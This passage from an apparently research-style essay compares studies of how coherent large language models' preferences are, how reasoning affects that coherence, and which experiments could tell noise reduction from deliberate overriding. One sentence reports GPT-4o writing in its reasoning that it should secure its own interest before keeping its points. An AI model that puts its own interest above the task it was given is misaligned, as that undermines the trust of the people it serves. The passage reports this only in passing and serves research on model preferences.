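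The results also conflict with a simple version of Mazeika and colleagues' claim that larger models are more coherent. Mini was more coherent than the larger standard model, with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, scored 60.0% and 58.2%, about the same as the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this directly.

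Both findings could be right, because the two groups measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether choices among a fixed set of outcomes fit together, while Ajayi and colleagues tested whether the choices still fit when an outcome becomes better or worse. A model could have few cycles among the original outcomes and still choose erratically when their details change.

On a third kind of test, the strongest models did much better than the others. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of between one and five years, only the smaller payment would arrive in time. Only frontier models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the smaller payment 95% to 100% of the time.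 Qwen3-4B-Instruct chose the larger one about half the time, mostly because of where it appeared in the question.

But a high score on this test doesn't always reflect sound planning. The smaller Claude models got their high scores with a simple either/or rule that stopped working at longer deadlines. The strict monotonicity test has a similar weakness, since a model can pass by ignoring the differences between the versions.

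### Deliberation or a more accurate comparison

Ajayi and colleagues' results could mean that extra computation makes each comparison less noisy. This explanation is simpler than the two-system one, in which the direct answer is a default that reasoning overrides when it conflicts with what the model values. In Mazeika and colleagues' formula, an option whose average utility is higher by 1 wins 76% of the time when both spreads are 1. If extra passes through the network halved the spreads, it would win 92% of the time. The model would appear more coherent even though its average utilities hadn't changed and reasoning hadn't overridden a default.

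Ajayi and colleagues' interpretation is closer to the second explanation. They think reasoning gives the model better access to an ordering it already has, rather than creating one. Their evidence is that reasoning helped least on the topics where the models were least coherent. But among the GPT-5.4 models, reasoning helped Nano most, and Nano was the least coherent, so the pattern is not consistent.

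Less noise can't explain every effect of reasoning on preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that chain of thought made a 4-billion-parameter model favour earlier payments more strongly but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Written reasoning can introduce new considerations or change the weight of existing ones, as when GPT-4o wrote that it should ensure its own interest before keeping its points. This changes what the model prefers, and could make its preferences more or less coherent.

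A better experiment would keep the weights and the prompt the same and record how many reasoning tokens each run actually produced. One group of runs would answer directly, one would reason freely, and one would write the same number of tokens of meaningless filler. If filler helped as much as reasoning, the extra forward passes could explain the gain. If only reasoning helped, its content would matter, but that still wouldn't show that the reasoning had overridden a default.

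The experiment should also include factual ladders, such as cities ranked by population, matched to the value ladders by how often direct answers are wrong. If reasoning helped equally with both, it would most likely be improving comparisons in general. Researchers should also score the two presentation orders separately, because a gain that came only from weaker position bias would be a gain in invariance.

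To test whether reasoning overrides a model's defaults, researchers would need the answer the model favours before its chain of thought begins and its overall ranking, estimated from separate questions. If reasoning mainly reduces noise, it should change answers that started close to 50/50 and leave confident ones alone. If it overrides defaults that conflict with the model's values, it should also reverse confident first answers that go against the ranking, but not equally confident ones that agree with it.

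Even a model that could do this would have trouble with the cycle among x, y and z. Making each answer more decisive would only strengthen the cycle. Reasoning would have to reverse one of the three majority choices to break it, but a model that gets each question in a fresh conversation has no access to its other two choices. It could still avoid the cycle by applying the same standard every time. Researchers could test whether it does by comparing its answers in separate conversations with its answers when all three questions appear together.
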